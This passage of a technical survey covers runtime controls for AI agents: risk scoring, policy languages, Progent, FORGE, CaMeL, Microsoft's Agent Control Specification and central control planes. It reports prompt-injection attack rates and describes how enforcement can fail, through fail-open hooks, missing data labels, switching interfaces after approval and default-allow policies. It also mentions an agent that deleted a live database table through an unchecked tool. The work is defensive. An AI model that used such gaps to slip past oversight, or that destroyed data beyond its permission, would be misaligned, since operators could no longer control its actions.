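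v = 1 − Π(1 − πⱼ)

Suppose the assistant has read a file with sensitivity 3 on a scale that ends at 4, and is ten steps into a task with a limit of 50. It now proposes sending an email outside the organisation. The data rule divides the highest sensitivity so far by the top of the scale, which gives 0.75. The step-count rule divides the steps taken by the limit, which gives 0.20. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.75) × (1 − 0.20) = 0.80. Depending on thresholds that the organisation sets, the system lets the action run, pauses it for advice or approval, or ends the task.

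### Problems with the scores

The formula assumes that violations are independent, meaning that breaking one rule does not change the probability of breaking another. This is often false for rules about the same action. The probability of at least one violation is 0.75 if the assistant breaks the step-count rule only when it also breaks the data rule, and 0.95 if it never breaks both together. Adding a duplicate of the data rule would raise the score from 0.75 to 0.94 without changing the risk.

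Many weak warnings can also add up to a strong one. Twenty rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues write that the score doesn't grow artificially with the number of rules, but later list this accumulation among their open problems.

The inputs aren't measured probabilities either. The 0.75 is a ratio of two sensitivity levels, and nobody has checked how often such an email breaks a rule. Kyvvu, a company Kaptein is affiliated with, has built a version of the system that treats the scores as measures of severity.

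These problems matter less for firm prohibitions. If the operator writes the email rule to return 1 whenever its conditions hold, the combined score is 1, whatever the other rules return. Kaptein and colleagues expect most rules to be yes-or-no rules like this.

The model's risk budget for a whole fleet of agents has a more serious flaw. Each task contributes the score of its last step, and the expected total must stay below a limit. Kaptein and colleagues reason that this score reflects the whole path because the rules can take earlier steps into account. But their data rule returns 0 for any action that doesn't send data outside. Suppose the system allows the assistant's email, which scores 0.75, and the assistant then finishes by updating a local task list. That last step scores 0, so the total omits the leak. If the system had instead blocked the email and ended the task there, the task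 would have contributed at least 0.75, although no data had left the company. A budget could avoid both errors by counting each task's highest score among the actions that ran.

The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so evidence on how well such rules work has to come from systems that implement parts of the idea.

### Rules on single calls: Cedar, Rego and Progent

Amazon's and PayPal's gateways use Cedar and Rego, which are general languages for access rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes them as suited to decisions that depend on who is asking, which groups they belong to, and what they want to use. Unlike a plain permission list, both languages can also check a call's arguments.

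Neither language keeps a history of its own, but other software can supply one. PayPal's gateway already gives its Rego rules the amount spent so far that month. In the same way, a harness could record whether the assistant has read a confidential file and pass that to Cedar:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"send_email",
  resource
)
when {
  context.has_read_confidential &&
  !(context.recipient like "*@example.com")
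};
```

This expresses the operator's rule, but most of the logic needed to enforce it is now in the software that sets `has_read_confidential`. Each new rule about earlier actions may need another such field.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks each tool call separately but changes its rules as the agent works. A language model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tools and arguments, and Progent blocks all other calls. After a tool returns new information, the model may propose a new list.

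In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first list permits only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary on Slack, a messaging service, so the second list adds tools for reading email and posting to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the third list permits messages only to that name.

An injected instruction could trick the model into adding a dangerous permission. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove logical statements, to compare the calls that the old and new lists permit. If the new list permits no additional calls, Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise, a person or a preset rule must approve it.

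In tests with GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup approved every expansion automatically. The first list alone cut it to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the first list and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer would have little to do.

Progent is a poor fit for the office assistant's rule. The employee asked for the email, so a list based on the request would probably permit it. The model could remove that permission after the assistant reads the confidential file, but nothing requires it to. An organisation can add fixed rules that take priority over the model's list, but these also check one call at a time.

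### Rules over event histories: FORGE

FORGE, the monitor described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, has a language that can refer to earlier events directly. It records messages, tool calls and tool results as a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Its rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. The office assistant's rule could look like this:

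```
Confidential(e) :- ConfidentialFile(e).
Confidential(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), Confidential(earlier).
Deny(a) :- OutsideEmail(a), Confidential(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The first line marks the result of reading a confidential file. The second line marks any event that depends on a marked event. FORGE applies this line repeatedly, so the mark can pass through any number of messages and agents. The third line denies an outside email that carries the mark.

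The paper's own example uses a narrower rule, which denies an outside email only if it depends on both sensitive data and untrusted input, such as a document from another company. This rule would catch many prompt injections, but it would permit the office assistant's email, because the assistant acted on an honest request and read only the company's own file.

FORGE treats a model's reply as dependent on every message in its context, so the mark reaches every later email in the same conversation, even one that contains only a public price list. Tether's context label spreads in the same way. A missing link is more dangerous than an extra one, because rules can't account for an influence that FORGE didn't record.

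History rules can also enforce the order of work. In one of the paper's case studies, a coding agent may upload its changes only if a security scan has passed since its last edit. In another, agents had to get approval before querying a drug database. They made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs when given only instructions, and none in 15 runs with FORGE. They reached the correct answer in every run either way.

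Enforcing such rules can help agents finish their work. When FORGE refuses an action, it explains why, which lets the agent correct its mistake. On airline tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the average success rate of three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 improved by 14.5 percentage points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse. FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

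### Tracking where data came from: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks each piece of data separately. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's two language models. The first receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, but never receives the data that the tools return. The second reads that data and extracts or summarises what the program needs, but can't call tools. An instruction injected into the data can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step.

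For the office assistant, the program might be:

```
account = read_file("/clients/4417/account.pdf")
summary = second_model("Summarise this account", account)
send_email(accountant, summary)
```

CaMeL runs the program and labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that such labels often have just two levels, with data either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. As in Tether, a value made from several others takes on the restrictions of all of them.

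Before each tool call, a policy function checks the labels on the arguments. In the example, `summary` carries the restrictions of `account`, so the policy can block the program from emailing it to the accountant. If the program also read a public price list, it could still email the list, which has its own label. CaMeL is more precise here than FORGE's rule, which would block both emails.

CaMeL's policies check one call at a time, however, so they are awkward for rules about a whole task, such as "every incident ticket must be resolved or escalated before the agent finishes". A control that can only allow or refuse actions also can't make an agent do something it has left out.

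CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check before the program starts. It translates the program into a map of all the orders in which its steps could run, then checks the map against rules written in temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". If one route through the program leaves a ticket open, CaMeLoT reports that route to the model, which can rewrite the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program. The check works only for agents that write a complete plan first.

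### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The table collects tests of the three systems on AgentDojo, including FORGE running the rules of FIDES, another label-tracking system. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) each present a rival system and also test CaMeL. *SecureClaw* tests Progent as well. The arrows go from the agent's result without the control to its result with it.

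| System | Tested by | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent | Ma and Schmid | 31.5% → 3.8% | 70.1% → 60.8% |
| FORGE, own rules | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 14.1% → 0.9% | 83.7% → 62.5% |
| FORGE, FIDES's rules | *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* | 14.1% → 0.6% | 83.7% → 33.2% |
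| CaMeL | Ma and Schmid | 31.5% → 0% | 70.1% → 29.9% |
| CaMeL, banking tasks only | Garby and colleagues | 0.8% → 0% (policies off → on) | 67–71% → 37.5% (policies off → on) |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the models and attacks differ. The agent in the FORGE tests also had a simple defence from the start: it repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. Ma and Schmid's figures for the undefended agent come from their main comparison. They had to adapt Progent and CaMeL to their test setup.

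Even so, agents clearly completed fewer tasks under the stricter systems. With FORGE's own rules, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, and with CaMeL it failed more than half in Ma and Schmid's test. FIDES's rules did worse than FORGE's because they refuse any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's context, while FORGE's can still allow an action if the user asked for it and its target comes from an acceptable source. The FORGE test probably understates FIDES's performance because it used AgentDojo's standard agent, whereas *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planner that hides some data from the model.

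Garby and colleagues' results help to separate the effect of CaMeL's two models from the effect of its policies. With the policies off, CaMeL resisted all but 5 of 622 attacks. In about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the program written for the user's task would never contain the tool call that the attacker needed. Turning the policies on stopped the remaining attacks but roughly halved the number of tasks completed. There were only 16 different tasks, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

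Against prompt injection alone, then, the policies added little protection and had large drawbacks. But the office assistant's email follows from an honest request, not an injection, so the first model would write it into the program, and only a policy that checks labels would stop it.

Some tasks are also lost because the rules are working. AgentDojo includes tasks, such as paying a bill according to instructions in a file, that conflict with any rule against letting untrusted data determine a payment. Garby and colleagues' own agent can make an explicit exception by marking such data as trusted. It completed 75% of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2 and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. Both failures came from the same task, where the attacker had replaced the payment instructions in the file.

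### An information barrier between two agents

The bank's advisory and trading agents need a rule that covers both of their paths. In Kaptein and colleagues' model, it works through the shared state:

1. The advisory agent reads about a pending deal, and the system records in Σ that this agent has data from the deal side of the barrier.
2. The advisory agent proposes handing a task to the trading agent.
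3. The rule looks up both agents in Σ, finds that the action would cross the barrier, and returns 1.

The advisory agent's own path contains the first step, but not what the trading agent has read or which side of the barrier it is on. The gap is wider if a third agent sits between them, such as a reporting agent that passes on the advisory agent's note without opening a deal file. The barrier then holds only if the record of the deal data is passed along with the note. Kaptein and colleagues suggest that a helper agent should at least return its highest sensitivity level and any barrier marks to the agent that called it, but they leave the details open.

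In Kyvvu's version, updates to the shared state take a moment to reach every copy, so the rule may miss a violation when many agents act at once. Waiting for every copy to agree would prevent this but slow the agents down. Either way, the bank needs a central service to hold the shared state.

Data labels have a similar problem when they aren't passed between agents. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) shows that a group of agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each one. An agent treats another agent's request like one from its user, so untrusted text in the request can become a trusted instruction. The paper's remedy is to send instructions and data separately and keep the labels on the data. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with shared labels. Agents also completed fewer tasks with shared labels, though the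 drop was modest for the strongest models.

A barrier can allow some exchanges. In another FORGE case study, one person has separate agents for private life, a manager, a project team and clients. The rules permit four of the 12 possible routes for questions between them. When the manager's agent asks about free time, the private agent's first draft mentions medical appointments. A rule that uses a language model rejects the draft, and the agent rewrites it to give only the available times. This is more useful than a refusal, but the language model could miss a private detail in another answer, and the case study doesn't measure how often that happens.

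### Getting the rules and labels right

All of these guarantees ensure only that the system follows its policy, so if a rule leaves out a condition, the system enforces the incomplete rule as written. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent on these grounds, because its guarantees depend on people writing correct and complete policies by hand.

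A language model that translates a written policy into formal rules can drop a condition or invent one. FORGE's developers therefore check that at least one rule covers each written requirement, and that a written requirement justifies each rule. As with Cedar, software can also check the rules for contradictions before anyone uses them. These checks cannot find requirements that are missing from the written policy.

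Labels are harder to maintain than rules because someone has to assign them to every source of data, and sources keep changing. Ma and Schmid tested what happens when labels are wrong. Their system, SecureClaw, stores sensitive values outside the agent and gives the agent a reference and a short summary instead. When they wrongly marked up to 20% of harmless fields as sensitive, no protected values leaked, and agents still completed about 82% of their tasks. When they left sensitive fields unmarked, leaks increased with the number of missed fields, but task completion barely changed, so an operator wouldn't notice the missing labels from the agents' performance.

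This suggests marking data as sensitive when in doubt, at least in a system like SecureClaw, where the agent can keep working with a reference to the data. In FORGE or CaMeL, an unnecessary label could block an action outright, so this caution would probably disrupt the agent's work more.

Someone also has to decide when a label can be removed. If the operator never allows exceptions, the assistant can't send the accountant even a summary that leaves out everything confidential. If a language model decides, a firm rule again depends on the model's judgement. A person could approve each release, which is reasonable if such emails are rare.

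Rules that depend on earlier actions can use any internal action the monitor records, including handovers between agents, but not the steps inside a program the monitor doesn't track. Their logic can be reused in another system that reports events in the same terms, although CaMeL also requires a different kind of agent. One team can oversee the rules for a whole organisation, but it also has to maintain the labels.

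## Applying one policy across different systems

A company that runs a coding agent and an office assistant may want the same email rule to apply to both. Copying the rule to the second system is easy, but the copy works properly only if the two systems have four things in common:

| What the systems need to share | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Names for the moments when a check runs | A rule meant to run before a tool call runs after it |
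| A description of the action | The rule looks for an address under `to`, but the second system calls it `recipient` |
| A policy language | Someone has to rewrite the rule |
| The meaning of each answer | The rule answers "ask a person", but the second system only understands "allow" and "deny" |

Rego and Cedar are policy languages, so they supply only one of the four.

### Microsoft's Agent Control Specification

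In April 2026, Microsoft released its Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of open-source packages for controlling agents. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* lists versions for Python, TypeScript, Rust, Go and .NET, and claims that the toolkit is the first to address all ten risks on a list from OWASP, a security non-profit. In its comparison with other products, Microsoft explains that the toolkit has a component for each kind of risk, but this doesn't mean it eliminates the risk.

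In June, Microsoft (2026) announced the Agent Control Specification (ACS), an addition to the toolkit intended to supply all four shared parts. Its central file, the manifest, specifies when to run each policy and which part of the action to check. The policy is a separate file, usually written in Rego or Cedar. The host (the software that runs the agent) calls the ACS engine at each of these moments and carries out its decision, which makes the engine the decision point and the host the enforcement point.

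ACS defines eight moments:

| Moment | When the check runs |
|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Before the agent starts |
| `input` | When a request arrives |
| `pre_model_call` | Before the model receives its prompt |
| `post_model_call` | After the model replies, before the host acts on the reply |
| `pre_tool_call` | Before a tool runs |
| `post_tool_call` | After a tool returns, before the result reaches the model |
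| `output` | Before the final answer leaves the agent |
| `agent_shutdown` | Before the session ends |

The list has no separate entry for a memory write or a handover to another agent, so a host would probably have to present these as tool calls to have them checked.

At each moment, the engine builds a policy input with up to five parts: the name of the moment, the value to check, details of the tool, the results of any classifiers or model judges, and a snapshot. The snapshot is the host's record of the current situation, such as the user's role and the agent's earlier tool calls.

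Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* defines five verdicts that a policy can give. "Allow" lets the action proceed, "warn" lets it proceed with a warning, and "deny" blocks it. "Escalate" sends the action for approval, and the host must refuse it if no approval system is available. "Transform" replaces the checked value, for example by swapping an email for a copy with a tracking code removed.

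These verdicts vary between versions. The original ACS handled redaction as a separate effect, and the toolkit's version made it the "transform" verdict. Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* describes an integration that can also return "steer", which gives the agent guidance instead of simply blocking it. ACS is still in public preview, so it may change again.

### The email rule in Python and Node

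For the office assistant, the main part of the manifest could look like this:

```
policies:
  email_rule:
    type: rego
    bundle: ./policy
    query: data.office.email.verdict

intervention_points:
  pre_tool_call:
    policy_target: $.tool_call.args
    tool_name_from: $.tool_call.name
    policy:
      id: email_rule

tools:
  send_email:
    clearance: internal
```

It tells the engine to run the email rule before each tool call and to check the call's arguments. The rule is in a Rego file:

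```
package office.email
import rego.v1

default verdict := {"decision": "allow"}

verdict := {"decision": "deny"} if {
  input.intervention_point == "pre_tool_call"
  input.tool.name == "send_email"
  "confidential" in input.snapshot.ifc.source_labels
  not endswith(input.policy_target.value.to, "@example.com")
}
```

Suppose the assistant is a Python program. When the model proposes the email to the accountant, the program sends the engine this snapshot:

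```
{"tool_call": {"id": "t1", "name": "send_email",
               "args": {"to": "accountant@example.org"}},
 "ifc": {"source_labels": ["confidential"]}}
```

All the conditions hold, so the verdict is "deny". If the company later rebuilds the assistant for Node, which runs JavaScript programs, it can keep both files unchanged. The Node program sends the same snapshot and should get the same verdict, because both programs load the same underlying engine.

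Microsoft's launch post shows this with a simpler rule that blocks all outside email. The conformance tests it mentions compare the .NET and Rust versions, so the Python and Node example illustrates the design but doesn't test it. Because the two programs share an engine, they are unlikely to get different results if they send it the same snapshot, but each program has to build that snapshot itself.

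### What the host still has to supply

The ACS engine keeps no state between calls. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)*, the engine's manual, makes the host responsible for tracking where data came from and supplying its labels, so the Node program must itself record that the assistant has read a confidential file.

If the host supplies too little information, the result depends on what is missing. In one test in Microsoft's *Tutorial 55*, the manifest points to a nonexistent location for the tool's name, so the engine can't find the name and denies the call. The engine also denies calls when the manifest is malformed or the policy engine fails.

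However, the manifest above doesn't mention the labels. If the Node program leaves them out, the engine reports no error. The condition about the confidential label fails, so the rule doesn't apply and the default verdict allows the email. The tutorial's email policy also allows anything its rules don't match. A safer policy would deny by default and allow an outside email only if the host supplies a list of labels that doesn't include "confidential".

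Differences between the toolkit's language versions have caused similar mismatches. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft from May, requires all five versions to follow one specification. Yet Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* reports that agents' identities began with `did:mesh` in Python and .NET and with `did:agentmesh` in the other three. A rule written for one prefix didn't match agents with the other, so a prohibition might not apply to them. Microsoft planned to adopt a single prefix. The same document warns that the toolkit allowed every action if nobody had loaded a policy, and that its dashboard could still show the agent as "governed".

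The toolkit provides adapters so that developers don't have to write all the host code themselves. Microsoft's *Framework Adapter Contract* (2025), a draft, covers ten frameworks and turns their tool calls into one common record. The frameworks' own hooks still differ, as these four recommended connections show:

| Framework | What the adapter does |
|---|---|
| LangChain | Checks the tool's name and arguments before the tool runs |
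| OpenAI Agents SDK | Checks the tool's name before the tool runs; a separate wrapper can also look for blocked text |
| AutoGen | Silently drops a forbidden message between agents |
| smolagents | Checks tool calls after each step |

A check that runs after the step can't stop an email that the step has already sent. The smolagents adapter also has an older method that wraps each tool and can act before the tool runs, but the draft marks that method as deprecated. If a developer sets no policy, the general default is a limit of 10 tool calls, but the adapter for OpenAI's SDK allows 50.

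Microsoft claims that ACS lets a team change frameworks without rewriting its policy. That is plausible for the policy files, but the team still has to check what information the new framework's adapter supplies and when it supplies it.

### One decision point behind four enforcement points

A shared decision point doesn't guarantee the same result everywhere, because each enforcement point has to translate the action into a request. In November 2026, Shaw tested this on Oathpost, the governance system from the first section. One decision point served four enforcement points: a wrapper around tools in the agent's code, a tool gateway, a web proxy, and a coding-agent hook.

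Shaw sent 1,540 test cases through the system. The 180 cases from Oathpost's own test suite covered its ordinary rules, and the 1,360 generated ones added inputs that programs often handle differently, such as unusual numbers, look-alike letters and alternative spellings of network addresses. Shaw used the wrapper's results as the standard for the other three and compared the decisions, the verdict on every rule, any changes to the arguments, and the audit records. A recorder captured the request that each enforcement point sent, and a dummy tool recorded whether it had run.

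Each enforcement point produced exactly the same results as the wrapper on the cases it could handle. This held for all 1,865 comparisons in each of three runs.

The five exceptions were generated cases that the hook never sent to the decision point. Before requesting a decision, the hook converts a call's arguments to a standard text format to measure their size. The converter rejected some values that the decision point accepts. The hook's code treated every conversion error as a sign that the input was too large, and was written on the assumption that the decision point would refuse such input too. The other three enforcement points sent the same cases to the decision point, which denied them.

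The hook didn't stop these calls in fail-open sessions (see the first section), so the coding agent's own permission settings would decide whether they ran. Shaw tested the hook on its own, so the tests don't show how often a real coding agent would have let such calls through. Shaw recommends setting every enforced role to fail closed and looking for similar faults in any checks that run before the decision point.

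### What the tests could and couldn't detect

Shaw also introduced faults deliberately, and the tests flagged all 2,660 cases in which a fault could make a visible difference. When an enforcement point dropped a call's arguments, comparing decisions alone would have missed 97 of the 217 affected cases, because no rule depended on the missing arguments and the decision stayed the same. The tests caught these cases because they also compared the requests. Such a fault does no harm until someone adds a rule that depends on the missing arguments.

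The tests were less effective at detecting small changes to the enforcement points' code. They missed 73 of 149 changes, though some of those had no effect on behaviour.

Oathpost's decision point evaluates each request with two engines, one in Python and one in Rego, and refuses to answer if they disagree about which rules failed. Of 343 altered versions that could run, 228 caused such a disagreement and 86 passed every test. This safeguard can't detect a mistake that affects both engines equally. Five faults in shared code were found only because a person had written down the expected answer, so tests with known answers are still needed alongside comparisons between systems.

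### Cases that an enforcement point couldn't carry

The exact agreement covers only the cases that an enforcement point could pass on without changing their meaning. Many cases contained information that some enforcement points don't send:

| Enforcement point | Compared with the wrapper | Couldn't be carried | Of these, due to the test setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | 345 | 1,195 (78%) | 878 |
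| Web proxy | 1,173 | 367 (24%) | 0 |
| Coding-agent hook | 347 | 1,188 (77%) | 857 |

Nearly three-quarters of the hook's gap came from how Shaw configured the tests. The hook can work out a file path or web address from the coding agent's own tools, but the tests presented every call as coming from an outside tool. The gateway's tests also supplied no destinations for its tools. The other gaps were real limits. For example, none of the three could pass on the expiry time of the caller's credential, and a web request can't describe a chain of people and agents acting on one another's behalf.

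The 77% also depends on the mix of cases, more than half of which concerned destinations. The gateway and the proxy both carried all 266 cases about arguments, but of the 859 about destinations, the gateway carried only three and the proxy carried 831. An operator should therefore look at the kinds of rules it needs rather than the overall percentage.

Missing information can make a rule useless without causing an error. If a call arrives with no destination, Oathpost marks a list of permitted destinations as "not applicable" and lets the call through. Such a list therefore gives no protection at a gateway that doesn't supply destinations. The wrapper, the gateway and the hook all gave the same result, so agreement between enforcement points doesn't prove that a rule works.

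The office assistant supplies the email's recipient as an argument, so a rule about recipients should work at the wrapper, the gateway and the hook. The web proxy passes on only the top-level fields of a request, so the rule won't find the recipient at the proxy if the mail provider puts it inside another field.

### The cost of each check

Shaw measured the delays with 77 cases that all four enforcement points could carry:

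| Enforcement point | Median delay | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Code wrapper | 39.5 ms | 68.1 ms |
| Coding-agent hook | 43.9 ms | 72.5 ms |
| Web proxy | 54.7 ms | 90.8 ms |
| Tool gateway | 91.8 ms | 139.9 ms |

These times include writing the audit record to a database, but the hook's figure excludes the time a coding agent takes to start the hook. Denied calls took nearly as long as allowed ones, so forwarding the call added little to the gateway's time.

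Microsoft advertises a latency of less than 0.1 ms for its toolkit, but says this covers only evaluating the rules. It expects messages between agents on different machines to take 5 to 50 ms in total. These figures therefore can't show whether Oathpost or Microsoft's toolkit is faster.

Shaw built Oathpost, wrote its tests and ran them on one laptop, using artificial requests. The order of the delays may hold elsewhere, but the exact times probably won't. The tests are good evidence that one policy can give consistent results at different enforcement points, but they don't show that other products achieve this.

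### The same effect through different interfaces

An agent that operates ordinary computer programs can often do the same thing in several ways. It might send an email by clicking a button, running a command or script, calling the mail provider's API directly, or using an MCP tool. *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a system that checks the action's effect, whichever interface the agent uses.

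Each interface has a translator that turns a request into a record with ten fields, including the person or agent responsible, the operation, the recipient and the kind of data. The policy uses only this record, so the same email gets the same decision whichever interface it is sent through.

When the policy allows an action, such as sending an email, the system issues a ticket that is valid for only one route, like the mail program's window. Just before the email leaves, the system translates the request again and checks that the effect, the route, the agent's history and the state of the target still match the ticket. If the agent tries to use the ticket on another route, the system cancels it and requires a new one, because a different route may have different defaults. For example, a mail command might automatically copy the message to a mailing list.

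The system also connects actions across interfaces. If the assistant reads a confidential file in a window and then tries to email its contents outside through an MCP tool, the system treats the two actions together as a disclosure and blocks the email unless the assistant has explicit permission. This rule is almost the same as the office assistant's.

Zhu and Wang tested their design on 1,732 scripted scenarios with 12 kinds of effect and five interfaces. They also tested simpler versions:

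| Control | Scenarios handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Guard on one interface | 576 (33%) |
| One policy shared by all interfaces | 1,440 (83%) |
| Full system | 1,732 (100%) |

On its own, the shared policy failed in 292 scenarios. In 96, the agent switched routes after getting permission, and in another 96, something changed between the decision and the action. In the remaining 100, permitted actions added up to a forbidden one. These failures show gaps in a shared policy, but the figures are weak evidence of how often they would occur in everyday use, because Zhu and Wang chose how many scenarios of each kind to include.

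The test also made translation easier than it would be in practice, because its requests were structured and real commands can be much harder to interpret. The system's guarantees cover only the routes the operator has listed, and a measurement like guardscope's could help find any that are missing.

### How frameworks change a tool's result

Information can also change on its way back from a tool. This matters for the email rule if the file tool labels its result as confidential. An MCP result can contain text, separate structured data, an error flag, and items such as images and links. Patodiya (2026), in *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, passed 18 prepared MCP results through four frameworks. In 13 of the 14 main cases, at least one framework kept information that another lost or changed.

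Google's Agent Development Kit preserved everything these cases required. OpenAI's and LangChain's frameworks usually kept structured data for the application's code but mostly didn't pass it to the model as a separate field. Microsoft Agent Framework turned structured data into ordinary text. A rule that checks a structured field for the confidential label could therefore work in one framework and fail in another. The safest approach would be to read the label as soon as the result arrives, before the framework converts the result.

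One artificial result contained "deny" in its structured data and "allow" in its text. With OpenAI's default settings, a program that read the version meant for the model got "allow". An optional setting changed this to "deny", while a LangChain option gave the program both answers so that it could detect the conflict. No agent acted on the result, but a real approval service could cause the same problem if its structured data and text disagreed.

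Programs can try to recover lost fields by parsing the text. Across 96 readings, parsing raised the number of correct results from 49 to 74. It also raised the number of wrong values from zero to five, and the number of values for fields absent from the original result from two to nine. A security rule should treat such uncertain values as missing and deny the action.

Some of the 13 differences would matter only to some programs. Most of the failures with images, links and similar items in OpenAI's framework came from added empty fields. When Patodiya ignored these fields, the framework passed seven of the eight cases instead of one. The tests used particular software versions and an MCP version from 2025, so a team that relies on these fields should repeat the tests after an upgrade.

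### Which parts of a policy travel

| Part of the policy | Does it travel? | What the new system needs |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's logic | Yes | The same policy language or engine |
| Limits on arguments | Usually | Matching names and formats |
| Limits on destinations | Sometimes | An enforcement point that receives the destination |
| Rules about who is acting | Sometimes | Matching identities and records of delegation |
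| Rules about earlier actions | Only with extra work | The same history and data labels |
| Permission for one particular action | No | A new check on the new route |

A shared policy can use only the internal actions that each host or enforcement point reports. It saves a team from rewriting the logic, but the team still has to test every connection. For the email rule, the team has each system attempt the forbidden email in a test environment, then checks that the request contained the recipient and the confidential label and that the answer was "deny". One team can maintain the policy files for all the systems, but it also needs a way to deliver them and confirm that each system uses the current version.

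## Managing controls from one place

A company whose agents share a policy still has to deliver it to each agent, confirm that the agent uses it, and find out afterwards what the agent did. A control plane is a central service for doing this. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* uses the term for an intermediary that also routes agents' requests, but routing is the job of a gateway, which a company can have without a control plane.

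A control plane receives information about an agent's internal actions only through enforcement points in frameworks, gateways, products and operating systems, which also carry out its decisions. It can let one team oversee the controls at those points, but it can't extend what they cover.

### The parts of a control plane

| Part | What it does | For the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agent register | Lists the agents, their owners and where they run | Names the team responsible for the assistant |
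| Policy store | Holds the rules and their versions | Holds the email rule |
| Distribution | Delivers each rule to the agents it applies to | Sends the email rule to the assistant |
| Decision service | Evaluates proposed actions | Denies the email to the accountant |
| Records | Collect actions and decisions from every agent | Show the file read and the denied email |
| Emergency stop | Cuts an agent off | Blocks the assistant's model and mail tool |

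The decision service is the decision point for many agents. It can run on a central server, or each agent can evaluate a local copy of the central rules.

The register matters because nobody will notice missing records from an agent they don't know about. A team can compare the register with the records to find agents that registered but never requested a decision. To find agents that never registered, the team needs another source, such as network logs or a scan of employees' computers.

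### From the compliance team to a running agent

Agent Control is an open-source control plane that Galileo, a company that sells tools for testing and monitoring AI, released in March 2026. It is separate from Microsoft's Agent Control Specification. Developers choose where checks happen by marking functions in the agent's code:

```
@control()
async def send_email(recipient: str, body: str):
    ...
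```

The server defines what each check does. Sheth claims in *Announcing Agent Control* that a compliance team can therefore update a rule for every agent with one change and without restarting any of them.

Suppose the compliance team finds that the office assistant has been putting full account numbers in emails. A new rule would reach the assistant in five steps:

1. **Someone writes the rule.** The team can use a web interface, such as the one Splunk describes for its monitoring product, and needs no access to the agent's code. According to Strands Agents, a rule specifies when to check, which data to inspect, how to assess the data and what to do about a match.
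2. **Someone attaches the rule to the assistant.** In Agent Control's setup instructions, creating a rule and attaching it to an agent are separate steps. A later edit can reach every agent that has the rule, but a new rule does nothing for an agent nobody has attached it to.
3. **The assistant fetches its rules.** It does this when it starts, and by default refreshes its local copy every 60 seconds.
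4. **The assistant calls `send_email`.** The marker sends the call's input to the server, or checks it against the local copy, before the function runs.
5. **The answer comes back.** "Deny" raises an error and the email doesn't go out. "Steer" returns guidance so that the model can try again. "Warn", "log" and "allow" let the call proceed.

The rule itself might look like this:

```
{
  "enabled": true,
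  "execution": "server",
  "scope": {"step_types": ["tool"], "stages": ["pre"]},
  "selector": {"path": "input"},
  "evaluator": {
    "name": "regex",
    "config": {"pattern": "\\b\\d{12}\\b"}
  },
  "action": {"decision": "deny"}
}
```

The rule blocks any tool call whose input contains a twelve-digit number. That is too broad, because it would also stop the assistant from looking up an account by its number, so the team should limit the rule to the email tool. Central distribution makes a mistake like this more harmful, since a bad rule can quickly reach fifty agents. It helps to run a new rule in "log" mode first, or to start with one agent.

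Sheth writes that the next request uses the new rule. That is plausible when the server evaluates the call, but an agent that uses its local copy of the rules may apply the old one for up to a minute. An agent that acts every three seconds could take 20 actions in that time.

### Central rules reach only the marked functions

Sheth opens with a story about an agent that deleted a table from a company's live database. A check in the code looked for the deletion command in the agent's database queries, but the agent deleted the table through a different tool call. Sheth blames the deletion on checks being scattered through the code. But the same thing could happen with Agent Control if a developer marked the query function and forgot the other tool, because the server would never receive the call to that tool and so couldn't apply its rules.

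A plugin for the Strands framework reduces this risk. It intercepts the framework's events, so it checks tool calls without a marker on each tool. Like other framework rules, the plugin can't follow what a tool does after the tool starts.

Strands Agents demonstrates the plugin with a banking agent that emails monthly summaries to customers. The agent looks up an account and drafts an email that includes the full account number. The draft matches a "steer" rule, which sends the model an instruction to keep only the last four digits and round the amounts. The model rewrites the draft. Two "deny" rules then check the call to the email tool for passwords and internal data, and the email goes out. Steering is more useful here than a refusal because the customer still gets the summary.

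However, the agent writes a draft first only because of an instruction in its system prompt. If the model skipped that step, the "steer" rule might have no draft to correct, and neither "deny" rule checks for account numbers. A third "deny" rule on the email tool, like the one above, would block emails that contain them.

The office assistant's original email rule is harder to express because the documented rules inspect the current step's input, output or tool name. The developer would have to pass in whether the assistant has read a confidential file.

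### Microsoft Agent 365

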